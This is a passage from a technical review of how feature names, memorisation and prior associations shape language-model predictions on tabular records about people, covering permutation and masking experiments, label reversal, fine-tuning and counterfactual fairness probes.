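A record about a person usually mixes values that are clear on their own with values that need a feature name. In the Adult dataset, "never married" is clear without one, but 52 could be an age or the number of hours worked per week. Some of the performance loss from permuting Adult's feature names probably comes from the numeric features. One of these is capital gain, which has the largest weight in T0's zero-shot predictions and can't be interpreted without its name.

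### When the name is the only text

Hegselmann and colleagues also tested T0 on health insurance claims, where names carry nearly all the meaning. Each medical condition is in effect a yes-or-no column, and a patient's record lists the names of the conditions that apply. The permuted version replaced every condition with a different one throughout the data. In the paper's example, the record of a patient with chronic gallbladder inflammation lists a fungal nail infection instead.

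One task was to predict which patients over 70 would die within the following months. The AUC scores were:

| Labelled examples | Correct conditions | Permuted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 1,024 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 4,096 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 16,384 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Here the permuted version was still behind after 16,384 examples, a thousand times as many as it needed to catch up on the public datasets. It also trailed at every sample size at predicting hospital admission. Each figure comes from a single run, and only about 2.6% of the patients in the first task died, so the final gap of 0.02 could be due to chance. The gaps at 1,024 and 4,096 examples are harder to attribute to chance, because both are 0.04 and in the same direction.

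A likely reason is the number of words the model has to relearn. Adult has 12 column names, and every training record contains all of them. The claims data have 14,095 conditions, but only about 40 fit into one patient's record, so many conditions will appear in only a handful of records, even among thousands of patients. The model also made fewer passes over the larger training sets. For the reasons given in the previous section, a prior should last longest in these circumstances.

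Rewording the condition names without changing their meaning had almost no effect. Hegselmann and colleagues replaced the official names with everyday terms ("hay fever" for "seasonal allergic rhinitis"), with other medical vocabularies and with jargon written by GPT-3. Zero-shot AUC on the mortality task stayed between 0.66 and 0.68. So T0's predictions depended more on what the names meant than on their exact wording, at least for these conditions.

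### Separating help from harm

If a model does worse with permuted names than with correct ones, either the correct names help or the wrong ones do harm. Sheem and colleagues reanalysed TabLLM in September 2026 to separate these explanations. They reran the 11-billion-parameter T0 on the same nine datasets and added a version missing from the original study, which replaces the names with neutral identifiers such as "feature_001" and leaves the rest of the list unchanged.

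That version makes it possible to measure both of the quantities defined in the first section. Content sensitivity compares correct names with wrong ones. Predictive utility compares correct names with masked ones. A simple identity connects them:

content sensitivity = predictive utility + (performance with masked names − performance with permuted names)

The term in brackets is the harm that wrong names do compared with having no meaningful names. It can be negative, if the model happens to do better with wrong names than with masked ones. The zero-shot results, in AUC, include examples of both:

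| Dataset | Content sensitivity | Predictive utility | Harm from permuted names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | +.139 | +.074 | +.066 |
| German Credit | +.066 | −.003 | +.069 |
| Bank | −.032 | +.089 | −.121 |
| Car | +.409 | +.300 | +.108 |
| Diabetes | +.087 | +.164 | −.077 |
| Average of all nine | +.112 | +.088 | +.024 |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

On German Credit, permuting the names lowered T0's AUC by .066. The whole drop came from the harm done by wrong names, which lowered the AUC by .069 relative to masked names. The AUC with correct names was .003 lower than with masked ones, so the drop isn't evidence that T0 has useful knowledge about credit. With only 1,000 borrowers, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for utility, the gain from correct names over masked ones, runs from −.047 to +.039, so correct names might still help or hurt a little.

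The Bank dataset, where the task is to predict which customers will take out a term deposit, shows the opposite. Compared with masked names, correct names raised T0's AUC by .089 and permuted names raised it by .121. Permuted names therefore did slightly better than correct ones, by .032, and a test that compared only those two would suggest that the names are useless. It is unclear why the permuted names did so well. They still mention loans, balances and phone calls, and a particular permutation can also put a name on a column where it happens to help.

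On Adult, roughly half of the drop came from losing helpful names and half from misleading ones. An auditor who treats the full .139 drop as the value of T0's knowledge about income would overstate that value almost twofold.

German Credit also shows why the masked version has to keep the original layout. Deleting the names raised zero-shot AUC from 0.53 to 0.66 in Hegselmann and colleagues' results, but replacing them with neutral identifiers, as Sheem and colleagues did, changed almost nothing. So the improvement must have come mostly from something other than removing the names' meaning, such as the shorter, simpler list.

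Content sensitivity also depends on how wrong the altered version is. In a separate experiment, Sheem and colleagues trained a conventional tree-based model on US and Korean health surveys and supplied it with known relations between variables, such as blood pressure rising with age. Reversing these relations made performance worse by .183 on their scale, while replacing them with random relations made almost no difference (−.001). The correct relations did not help in either case, with a utility of −.002. An experimenter can therefore make a model look very dependent on a piece of knowledge by choosing a sufficiently damaging alternative.

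### How neutral is "feature_001"?

Even names masked to remove their meaning may affect a language model's predictions, because its training text includes many numbered lists and it may not treat every number alike. To check this, Sheem and colleagues produced 24 masked versions of each dataset. All versions used the same identifiers but assigned them to the columns differently, so sex might be "feature_003" in one version and "feature_009" in another.

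The average utility of the correct names was positive in all 24 versions, ranging from +.088 to +.124. The version in the table above is at the bottom of that range. For Adult, utility ranged from +.055 to +.106, and for German Credit from −.040 to +.045. On four of the nine datasets, the estimate was positive in some versions and negative in others. Sheem and colleagues could confirm that the sign changed only for Jungle, a dataset of board-game positions. Uncertainty from the limited number of test records explained at most about a fifth of the variation on any dataset.

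The choice of identifier also affected average utility, which was +.072 with "Field A", +.079 with "Variable A" and +.089 with "feature_001" in the same comparison.

One masked version isn't enough to measure the effect of masking, because the result can depend on how the columns are numbered. If a bank masked the column names in its loan records once and accuracy dropped by 0.02, numbering the same columns differently might produce a drop of 0.06 or none at all. Running several numberings and reporting the range takes little extra work, at least when no retraining is involved.

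### What happens after fine-tuning

All the figures for T0 in the last two subsections are zero-shot. Sheem and colleagues then fine-tuned T0 on records with correct names and, separately, on the same records with masked names, in the same order and for the same 30 epochs. The average benefit of the correct names shrank quickly:

| Labelled examples | Average utility of correct names | 95% interval |
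|---|---|---|
| 0 | +.088 | +.034 to +.153 |
| 4 | +.073 | +.012 to +.144 |
| 32 | +.035 | +.017 to +.054 |
| 512 | +.007 | +.003 to +.011 |

This decline doesn't depend on how the masked columns are numbered. Across all 24 versions, utility after 512 examples was between +.002 and +.010. Sheem and colleagues attribute the decline, and similar results in their other experiments, to the masked version catching up. A model that sees "feature_009: 52" in enough records can learn how that number relates to income without knowing that it stands for hours worked.

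Results for individual datasets varied a lot around the average. On two of the nine datasets, utility was at least as high at 512 examples as at zero, and it fell at every step on only two. The experiment also covers only one model, which is old. A newer model may have stronger or more detailed associations, which could take more than 512 examples to become redundant, or fewer if the model also learns faster.

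The fine-tuning method is another reason for caution. Like the original study, Sheem and colleagues trained about 1.1 million added weights and left T0's 11 billion original weights unchanged, so any associations T0 had with "divorced" are still in those original weights. The training changes how the model uses these associations on records like those in the training set, but it could suppress them less on records that look different. Adjusting every weight might give different results, but these experiments didn't test that.

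A utility close to zero can also mean that the model can get the same information from other columns. In a simulation with a conventional tree-based model, Sheem and colleagues added a value calculated from several columns. It contributed almost nothing (+.002) because the model could reconstruct it from those columns, but when they removed the columns, it contributed +.242. Likewise, a staff file with a column for maternity leave still reveals a good deal about sex after an analyst masks the heading for sex, so a utility of zero for that heading doesn't rule out that sex affects the predictions.

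### What published tests can support

Sheem and colleagues also reviewed how other researchers had interpreted such tests. They collected 25 comparisons in which researchers had altered or removed some piece of meaning, drawn from nine studies of tables and text, including LIFT and TabLLM. In 18 of these comparisons, the researchers explicitly claimed that the meaning improved predictions. A comparison supports that claim only if it removes that meaning, keeps all other information and its format, and uses the same model and training procedure.

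Only one of the 18 met all three conditions. Eleven failed at least one, and the published descriptions of the other six were too vague to tell. The one that passed concerned TabuLa-8B, the fine-tuned version of Llama 3 from the first section. Its developers found that meaningful column headings help when there are few labelled examples and help less as the number grows, as the reanalysis of T0 also found.

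*LIFT*'s comparison of correct and shuffled names shows that GPT-3's predictions depend on the names, but not that correct names improve them, because it has no suitable masked version. ConTextTab is a more recent model whose developers came closer to a suitable comparison. They replaced the column names with generic identifiers, but didn't make clear whether they had kept the training procedure the same.

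The review is small, and the authors chose the studies from their own reading instead of searching systematically. Two people separately assessed every comparison, and at first they agreed on whether other information had stayed the same in only 15 of 25. After they switched to a fixed list of checks, their verdicts matched on 15 of the 18 claims. A claim can still be true even if its comparison failed. Feature names may well have helped in many of these studies, but nobody has properly measured by how much.

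### Names that decide which columns count

Feature names can influence a prediction before any training on the records begins. Some analysts ask a language model which columns to keep, then train a conventional model on only those columns. In *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, Memar, Wang and Agah (2026) tested how much this choice depends on the columns' names, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B without fine-tuning.

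For each of six datasets, the model saw the column names and summary statistics, such as the average and range of a number or the most common categories. It then picked a subset of the columns. Memar and colleagues repeated this with masked names and with shuffled names, while the statistics stayed with their true columns. They kept the number of chosen columns the same each time, because a larger subset would usually predict better regardless of which columns it contained. They then trained a tree-based model on the chosen columns.

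Correct names led to much better choices on the three datasets with numerical outcomes. The final model's explained share of variation was 0.20 higher than with masked names and 0.16 higher than with shuffled ones. On the three datasets with categorical outcomes, including Adult, the average gains in AUC were only 0.016 over masked names and 0.008 over shuffled ones. Shuffled names did slightly better than masked ones in both groups, though with so few datasets the difference may not mean much. These results therefore show no sign of the extra harm that wrong names did to T0 on German Credit.

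Memar and colleagues also hid the name of the outcome. The model wasn't told that the task was to predict, say, income, so it chose columns that seemed useful in general and couldn't use a specific association, such as married people earning more. The effect of names could be larger in practice, because an analyst would normally state what the model should predict.

Errors at this stage are hard to undo because a tree-based model can't learn anything from a removed column, whereas a fine-tuned model can unlearn a wrong association if it sees enough records that contradict it. In the main part of the study, where the prompts did describe the dataset and the task, Qwen kept about 30% of the columns on average. The final model's AUC on Adult was 0.867, compared with 0.922 with every column. Memar and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on ten other datasets to train two versions of Qwen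 to pick better columns, but both versions did slightly worse on Adult (0.852 and 0.856).

### Have the models seen the answers?

Correct names might also help because they let the model recall specific rows, and their answers, from pretraining. The public datasets in these experiments have been online for years, so their rows may have been in the pretraining data. Shuffling the names would then make a row harder to recognise, and performance would fall even if the model had learned no general association between education and income.

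In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for this kind of memory. One test gives the model the opening rows of a dataset's file and checks whether it can continue the file word for word. They found that the models had memorised many popular tabular datasets. With labelled examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the models also predicted better on datasets from their training period than on datasets released later, though their predictions on the later ones were still useful.

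Memorization can't easily explain two of T0's results. The insurance claims were private, so they are very unlikely to have been in T0's training data, but permuting the names of the conditions still lowered its zero-shot AUC from 0.70 to 0.62. The score of 0.26 on Adult with permuted values also points to general associations. If a model relied on memorized rows, the altered records wouldn't match any of them, and its score should be near 0.5. Scoring far below chance requires a consistent rule about what the words mean.

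Memorisation could still have inflated the benefit of correct names on particular public datasets, including the +.074 on Adult. The same model might gain less from correct names on an employer's staff records, which aren't on the internet. Asking a model to recite a dataset can confirm memorisation but can't rule it out, because a model that fails may have retained enough of a row to guess the answer.

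### Averages can hide a small group

The biggest limitation of all these experiments is that they score performance over everyone in the test set, so errors about a small group barely affect the score. After 512 examples, average AUC differed by only .007 between correct and masked names, but a model could still treat a small group very differently depending on which names it was given.

Suppose that a group makes up 1% of the high earners and 1% of the low earners in a test set. AUC is the share of pairs, each with one high earner and one low earner, that the model ranks correctly. About 2% of those pairs include at least one member of the group (1 − 0.99² = 0.0199). Now suppose that the model ranks 88% of all other pairs correctly, which is about what T0 managed on Adult after 512 examples, but does no better than a coin toss on the pairs that involve the group. The overall AUC falls by

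0.0199 × (0.88 − 0.50) ≈ 0.0076

A model that had learned nothing useful about how these people compare with anyone else would therefore lose about as much AUC as the remaining difference between correct and masked names. In Adult, a group of that size would have almost 500 members. Divorced women engineers would usually make up a much smaller share of a company's staff file.

Gains for one group can also cancel out losses for another. If correct names improve predictions for married men but worsen them for widowed women, the average may not change. And because AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, two models with the same AUC can put very different numbers of women above a bank's loan cut-off.

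Hegselmann and colleagues warned that language models tend to reproduce stereotypes, and said that sensitive tasks such as predicting income require further analysis by subgroup. They didn't report results for separate groups, but an auditor can do this analysis with existing records and the two fine-tuned copies described in the first section, checking whether masking the names changes predictions most for the groups with the fewest training examples.

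## Experiments that contradict what the names suggest

Shuffling or masking feature names takes information away from a model. Researchers can also keep the names and supply examples that contradict the relation those names suggest, so that the model's prior conflicts with the data. Most of these experiments have put the examples in a prompt and used physics formulas or text classification. There is less evidence from fine-tuning, and very little of it concerns records about people.

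### Twenty scientific datasets

In November 2026, Ma and colleagues published a study of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V3.2. The study used only in-context learning, not fine-tuning. Its 20 datasets come from nine scientific fields, and the task is always to predict a number, such as soil strength or the daily trips from a bike-share station. Two datasets contain measurements of human teeth, with sex among the features, but none concerns anyone's income, credit or job.

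Ma and colleagues scored predictions with R², the share of variation in the outcome that the predictions explain. Perfect predictions score 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0. The table gives medians across models and datasets.

| Examples in the prompt | No names | Correct names | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.4 | −0.335 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.346 | 0.343 |
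| 10 | 0.311 | 0.547 | 0.236 |
| 25 | 0.582 | 0.745 | 0.163 |
| 50 | 0.762 | 0.849 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 0.825 | 0.865 | 0.040 |

Correct names improved predictions in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and dataset with five examples. Most of the benefit was gone by 100 examples, and the fine-tuned T0 similarly lost most of it after a few hundred.

The prompts without names also had a different layout, and Sheem and colleagues warn that such differences can distort a comparison. Ma and colleagues therefore repeated the five-example test in a fixed format. Every column had a code such as "x1", and a list of definitions gave either the column's real name or a description like "input variable 1". Feature names raised the median R² by 0.305 in this format and by 0.334 in the original, so the layout explains little of the gain.

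The fixed format also replaced value words with codes, so that "male" might become "v1_1". On the nine datasets with text values, the feature names improved R² by 0.274, and restoring the original value words added another 0.214. On the two datasets about teeth, value words contributed about as much as feature names. Masking only the feature names would therefore have left much of the meaning in place. Ma and colleagues restored all the text values together, so the contribution of the words for sex is unknown.

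Shuffling the feature names reduced the gain at five examples from 0.343 to 0.046. Nearly all of the remaining gain came from the name of the outcome, which was still correct. Compared with a prompt that named only the outcome, shuffled feature names changed R² by 0.010, which is within chance. Wrong names were therefore about as good as no names here, but on German Credit they made T0's zero-shot predictions worse.

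One possible reason is that five rows are often enough to expose a mismatch. A column headed "temperature" that contains only zeros and ones is obviously misnamed, and so is an "occupation" column that contains "female". But if someone swaps the names "years at the company" and "years in current role", both columns still look plausible.

### Swapping two names

Ma and colleagues tested that second kind of mistake with 25 tasks based on textbook formulas. Each formula has two inputs that share a unit but have different effects. For example, the amount by which a loaded beam bends depends on its width and depth:

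deflection = C / (width × depth³)

In all five examples in the prompt, the width equalled the depth, so the examples fitted the correct formula just as well as the one with width and depth swapped. The test beams had unequal sides, so a model could predict their deflection only by using what it associated with the names.

To measure which formula a model followed, the researchers asked for two predictions, with the two input values exchanged in the second:

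relation score = log(prediction / prediction after exchange) / log(true value / true value after exchange)

A beam 100 mm wide and 200 mm deep bends a quarter as much as one 200 mm wide and 100 mm deep. A model that predicts deflections of 2 mm and 8 mm, respectively, scores log(1/4) / log(1/4) = +1. A model that predicts 8 mm and 2 mm scores −1, and one that predicts equal deflections scores 0.

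The median score was positive for all 25 tasks with correct names, negative for all 25 after the researchers swapped the two names, and about zero with neutral descriptions such as "first geometric dimension". The numbers in the examples were the same each time, so the names alone produced the reversal.

### Adding examples that contradict the names

In 12 of the tasks, Ma and colleagues replaced some or all of the five examples with ones that contradicted the names. In these examples, width and depth differed, and the deflection followed the formula with width and depth swapped. With correct names, the median score fell from +0.89 with no contradicting examples to +0.56 with one, 0.00 with four and −0.24 with five. Without names, the median with five was −0.86. The models therefore still shifted towards the contradicting examples when they had correct names, but less than they did without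 names.

The researchers summarise this as a prior weight, the share of a prediction that comes from the names rather than the examples:

prior weight = (score with names − score without names) / (1 − score without names)

The denominator is the distance between the score a model gets by following the examples without names and the score it would get by following the names completely. With five contradicting examples, the prior weight was (−0.24 + 0.86) / (1 + 0.86) = 0.33. Averaged over one to five contradicting examples, it was 0.43.

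In another experiment with 20 examples per prompt, the prior weight declined towards zero as more of the examples contradicted the names. Ma and colleagues compared this decline with that of an ideal Bayesian learner, which starts with some probability that the relation suggested by the names is right and lowers the odds of that relation by a fixed factor for every contradicting example. The last two columns below come from fitting that learner to each model.

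| Model | Prior weight, five-example test | Starting probability | Factor per contradicting example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.81 | 92% | 1.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 90% | 1.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 81% | 1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.29 | 72% | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 | 60% | 1.07 |

For Gemini 3 Flash, a starting probability of 92% means odds of 11.5 to 1. Six contradicting examples divide those odds by 1.52⁶, or about 12, which makes the two relations roughly equally likely. This estimate is rough because the figures are medians over different tasks.

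Ma and colleagues conclude that four of the five models behave much like the Bayesian learner. They fitted the learner to prompts with up to five contradicting examples, then used it to predict the scores for prompts with 8 to 20. For those four models, the average error was at most 0.10 on a scale from −1 to +1, but typical errors on individual tasks were between 0.26 and 0.58. The exception, DeepSeek-V3.2, moved towards contradicting examples faster with names than without them, which couldn't happen if the names acted only as a prior.

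The prior weight also varied widely between associations. It was 0.17 for one formula about bending but 1.00 for the strength of soil, which means that predictions followed the names even when all five examples contradicted them. On the soil task, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the names even when all 20 examples contradicted them. A model's average prior weight is therefore a poor guide to how it would treat a particular association, such as the one between divorce and default.

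### Examples that agree with the prior

Examples can also make a model use its prior knowledge less, even when they are consistent with that knowledge. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, gave GPT-5.2 sixty science problems that each required a known formula. They then added ten solved examples calculated with the same formula. Accuracy fell from 88% to 73% in economics but rose from 55% to 69% in geoscience. In every field, the model derived fewer answers from the formula and produced more by fitting a pattern to the examples.

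Ma and colleagues regard this as Bayesian updating, because a prior counts for less as examples accumulate. That explains why the prior plays a smaller role, but not why accuracy fell in economics, because examples that agree with a formula should make a Bayesian learner more confident in it. The model may instead have switched to a different method when it saw examples, though Jang and colleagues inferred the method from the model's written reasoning, which may not match how it reached the answer. If prompted models do switch methods, their sensitivity to examples is an unreliable guide to how fine-tuning would change them.

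### Reversed answers in a prompt

A simpler way to oppose a prior is to reverse the outcome labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight text classification tasks. The prompts contained up to eight examples, with either correct or systematically wrong answers. In the reversed version of a film review task, for instance, every positive review had the label "NEG".

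These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of correct answers, and the other three show how the model's answers split after eight reversed examples.

| Task | No examples | Correct examples | Reversed: true answer | Reversed: answer the examples implied | Reversed: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 | 0 |
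| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4 | 93.7 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 0 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 | 27.0 | 14.1 |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 20.8 | 35.3 |

On the film reviews, the model's answers were little better than chance, whether judged against the true sentiment or the one the examples implied. On news topics, about a third of its answers matched neither the true topic nor the implied one. Krishna Kumar concludes that when examples contradict what the answer words mean, small models become incoherent instead of learning the reversal.

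The paper's main measure, an "override rate" of exactly zero, adds no evidence for this because it counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which no answer can do. The percentages in the table are better evidence, but they leave open whether the model had failed to learn the reversal or had partly learned it. On the film reviews, the model's accuracy was still falling as the number of reversed examples rose from one to eight.

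Results with longer prompts suggest that the model was partway to adopting the new label meanings. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) mostly used the same Llama model. In one task, the model classified the sentiment of sentences from financial news, with the meanings of "Positive", "Neutral" and "Negative" rearranged. It eventually adopted the new meanings, but needed many more examples than in the paper's main tasks, which asked it to answer as a particular personality and required fewer than 128.

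A model's earlier training also matters. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training models to follow instructions had weakened their ability to follow examples with reversed answers. Fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary symbols as answers restored this ability, although that training included no reversed answers.

None of these prompts described people, but Liu and colleagues reversed the answers in prompts containing census and credit records. A later section covers what happened to the gaps between groups.

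### Reversed answers in fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on a reversed task, using Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and a set of 250 puzzles called Navigate. Each puzzle lists movements, such as "Take 8 steps left", and asks whether they lead back to the starting point. In the reversed version, the model had to answer "No" if the movements did and "Yes" if they didn't.

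The researchers set aside 100 puzzles for testing and used between 3 and 150 of the others as examples. They compared three methods: putting examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on the examples, and fine-tuning on prompts that themselves contained examples. They repeated each experiment five times.

Bornschein and colleagues report that prompting alone "struggles severely" on the reversed task and that both kinds of fine-tuning do "significantly better", especially the combined method. They chart the scores without listing the numbers. With fewer than ten examples, the ordinary fine-tuned model was close to guessing. It still scored higher than the prompted model, which was solving the puzzles but using "Yes" and "No" in the usual way.

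Some of fine-tuning's advantage may have little to do with priors, because it also makes better use of additional examples when nothing is reversed. Over 23 ordinary tasks, Gemma 2 27B's average accuracy was:

| Method | 30 examples | About 150 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 64.6% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 62.6% | 72.6% |
| Both combined | 72.3% | 81.8% |

A fairer measure of how well each method overrides a prior would be how much accuracy it loses when the answers are reversed.

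*DATE-LM* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for tracing a model's answers back to its training data, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of true and deliberately corrupted facts. The model gave the corrupted answers much more often afterwards, even though it had probably learned many of the true ones in pretraining.

The closest result for records about people comes from Hegselmann and colleagues, who swapped the value words in the census data. The swap made T0's predictions worse, but fine-tuning on a few hundred records undid most of the damage. Together, these experiments suggest that changing a model's weights overrides a prior more readily than putting a few examples in a prompt.

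### One attribute among many

A model used by an employer or bank may associate an attribute, such as being divorced, with an outcome that is only weakly related to it, or unrelated. This problem is more common than a complete reversal, which such models rarely need to unlearn. Fine-tuning may correct this kind of association much more slowly than a reversal, because each record provides far less evidence against it.

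For example, suppose a model gives its preferred answer to a puzzle a probability of 90%, but the training data gives the opposite answer. The training data's answer has a probability of 90% if the task is reversed and 10% if it is normal, so it is nine times as probable if the task is reversed.

Suppose the model's prior gives divorced employees a 25% chance of leaving, but the true figure is 15%, the same as for comparable colleagues. Each divorced employee who stays is evidence for the true figure by a factor of 0.85 / 0.75 = 1.13, and each one who leaves is evidence for the prior by a factor of 0.25 / 0.15 = 1.67. If 3 out of 20 leave, matching the true figure, the combined evidence for that figure is only a factor of 1.13¹⁷ / 1.67³, or about 1.8. Roughly 74 divorced employees would provide as much evidence as a single reversed answer.

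Fine-tuning's updates are similarly lopsided, although it doesn't weigh evidence in this way. Under the standard training objective, each record shifts the model's log-odds in proportion to the difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. For the reversed answer, that difference is 0.9. For divorced employees, the shifts from those who leave and those who stay mostly cancel out, leaving an average difference of 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. Every record in a reversed dataset also trains the model on the reversal, while only divorced employees' records directly show how divorce relates to leaving. More passes over the data can make up for weak shifts, but they risk the overfitting described earlier.

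A model can also learn a reversal while keeping all of its associations. Gemma can solve the reversed Navigate puzzles by working out whether the movements return to the start, as before, and then giving the opposite answer. Bornschein and colleagues found that fine-tuned models did better when the prompt stated that all the answers were reversed. Likewise, a model could learn to predict reversed incomes while still ranking people by the same stereotypes. But to stop using marital status, it would have to change how it treats that attribute without changing how it treats education and occupation.

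But fine-tuning a model to override what it knows in some cases can make it worse in others, where it should rely on that knowledge. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested models on questions containing a counterfactual assumption, such as obesity leading to weight loss. Fine-tuning lowered Llama's accuracy on the questions where the assumption was irrelevant.

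These studies show that fine-tuning can overturn a model's prior when the whole dataset contradicts it. None of them fine-tuned a model on records in which only one personal attribute had lost its usual link to the outcome, and their results don't show how many divorced employees' records it would take to correct a false association with divorce.

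## Changing one attribute of one person

An auditor can check whether a fine-tuned model reacts to someone's sex or marital status by changing that attribute in the person's record, running the model again and comparing the two predictions. This method, called a counterfactual probe, needs no access to the training records. But its result depends on what else in the record changes along with the attribute, and the probe alone doesn't show whether the model learned its reaction from the training records or had it before fine-tuning.

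### The simple flip

The simplest probe changes one feature value and leaves the rest of the record alone. For a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000, it takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a woman's record and note the probability of "Yes".
2. Replace "The sex is female" with "The sex is male".
3. Run the model again and note how far the probability has moved.
4. Check whether it has crossed the threshold for predicting "Yes", which is 0.5 here.

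The auditor repeats this for every woman in the test set, then does the reverse for the men. These are invented results for four women:

| Woman | As "female" | As "male" | Change | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.46 | 0.53 | +0.07 | Switches to "Yes" |
| B | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.15 | Stays "No" |
| C | 0.70 | 0.74 | +0.04 | Stays "Yes" |
| D | 0.52 | 0.48 | −0.04 | Switches to "No" |

The flip raises the probability by 0.055 on average. The average absolute change is larger, at 0.075, because D's decrease no longer offsets the increases.

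Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, count the switches in each direction separately:

positive switch rate = predictions that switch from "No" to "Yes" / all original "No" predictions

negative switch rate = predictions that switch from "Yes" to "No" / all original "Yes" predictions

Both rates are 50% for these four women, although the average change favours men. B's probability moves the most, but her prediction stays the same because she is far from the threshold. An auditor who reports only switches would miss this change. The average includes it but doesn't show how many decisions changed.

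### Records that can't exist

Changing one attribute can make a record contradict itself. In the Adult dataset, for example, changing only a person's sex can produce a male wife or a female husband.

| Version | Serialized record |
|---|---|
| Original | The sex is female. The relationship is wife. The occupation is clerical. |
| Simple flip | The sex is male. The relationship is wife. The occupation is clerical. |
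| Consistent flip | The sex is male. The relationship is husband. The occupation is clerical. |
| Flip with a new occupation | The sex is male. The relationship is husband. The occupation is repair work. |

Hegselmann and colleagues' regressions on T0's zero-shot answers and on real incomes show how much the choice of version matters. Suppose that each regression gives a particular wife a 50% chance of earning more than $50,000:

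| Change to her record | T0's answers | Real incomes |
|---|---|---|
| "Female" becomes "male" | 93% | 67% |
| "Wife" also becomes "husband" | 84% | 39% |

For T0, the simple flip produces a larger effect than the consistent flip, in the same direction. For real incomes, the two flips have opposite effects, so an auditor could conclude that the same regression favours men or that it favours women, depending on which flip they used.

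A regression adds up the weights for "male" and "wife", but a language model processes the words together, and its prediction for a male wife could reflect what it associates with data errors or with same-sex marriage. Fine-tuning has little influence on that prediction because the 1994 census records contain hardly any male wives. The model might therefore respond differently than it would to any real applicant.

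Dahal and Kacker (2026), in *TabChange*, point out that most fairness tests still use simple flips. Their method first measures how much the attribute reveals about the other columns. If it reveals little, the method makes a simple flip. Otherwise, a neural network compresses the record, removes traces of the old attribute and rebuilds the record with the new one. In 8 of 11 tests that changed a single attribute, this method produced more records that were both realistic and close to the original than rival methods did. But a realistic record follows the patterns in the data, and the attribute may not cause some of those patterns.

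### Counterfactual fairness

A more demanding probe asks what the whole record would have looked like if the person had belonged to another group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to an individual if it would be the same in that imagined world:

P(prediction if A were a | this person's record) = P(prediction if A were a′ | this person's record)

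Here A is the protected attribute, a is the person's actual group and a′ is another group. Unlike a simple flip, this also changes everything the attribute causes.

The calculation requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others. Valério and colleagues illustrate it with a tax authority's fraud model. They assume that income, on a scale from 0 to 1, depends on nationality and on a personal component:

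income = 0.5 + 0.2 × local + personal component

Bob is a local (local = 1) with an income of 0.9, so his personal component must be 0.2. To find his immigrant counterpart, the auditor keeps that component, sets "local" to 0 and recalculates his income as 0.7. The model is fair to Bob if it gives both versions of him the same probability of fraud. Changing only "local" would have compared him with an immigrant who earns 0.9.

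The two probes can reach opposite verdicts. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. In the simplest version, preference for red is the sum of group (0 or 1) and aggressiveness. A driver in group 1 with a preference of 3 therefore has an aggressiveness of 2. The table shows the risk score from two possible formulas:

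| Formula for the risk score | Original driver | Simple flip | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for red | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Preference for red − group | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The formula that ignores ethnicity passes the simple flip, but it charges members of this group more for liking red cars. The other formula uses ethnicity to recover the driver's true aggressiveness, so it fails the simple flip but is counterfactually fair.

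If a model doesn't use an attribute as an input, changing only that attribute can't change its predictions. Valério and colleagues trained three conventional classifiers on COMPAS without race, then used estimated causal models to work out what each defendant's record would have been if their race were different. Changing white defendants to black switched between 27% and 42% of the predictions that a defendant would not reoffend. Changing black defendants to white switched between 28% and 39% of the predictions that a defendant would reoffend. The predictions switched because of changes in features such as prior convictions, which the causal models treated as partly an effect of race.

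The accuracy of such results depends on the causal model. In an experiment with artificial data, Valério and colleagues tested the same logistic regression under different causal assumptions. The positive switch rate was 58% when they allowed the protected attribute to affect both of the other features, but 0.4% when they ruled out an effect on one of them. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the equations behind a counterfactual generally cannot be proved wrong, even with experimental data, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations.

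The same problem arises with the clerical worker. To decide whether she would have had a different job as a man, an auditor needs an equation for how sex affects occupation, and reasonable people will disagree about that equation. Changing "wife" to "husband" along with her sex requires much weaker assumptions, since it only keeps the record from contradicting itself.

### Counterfactuals written by a language model

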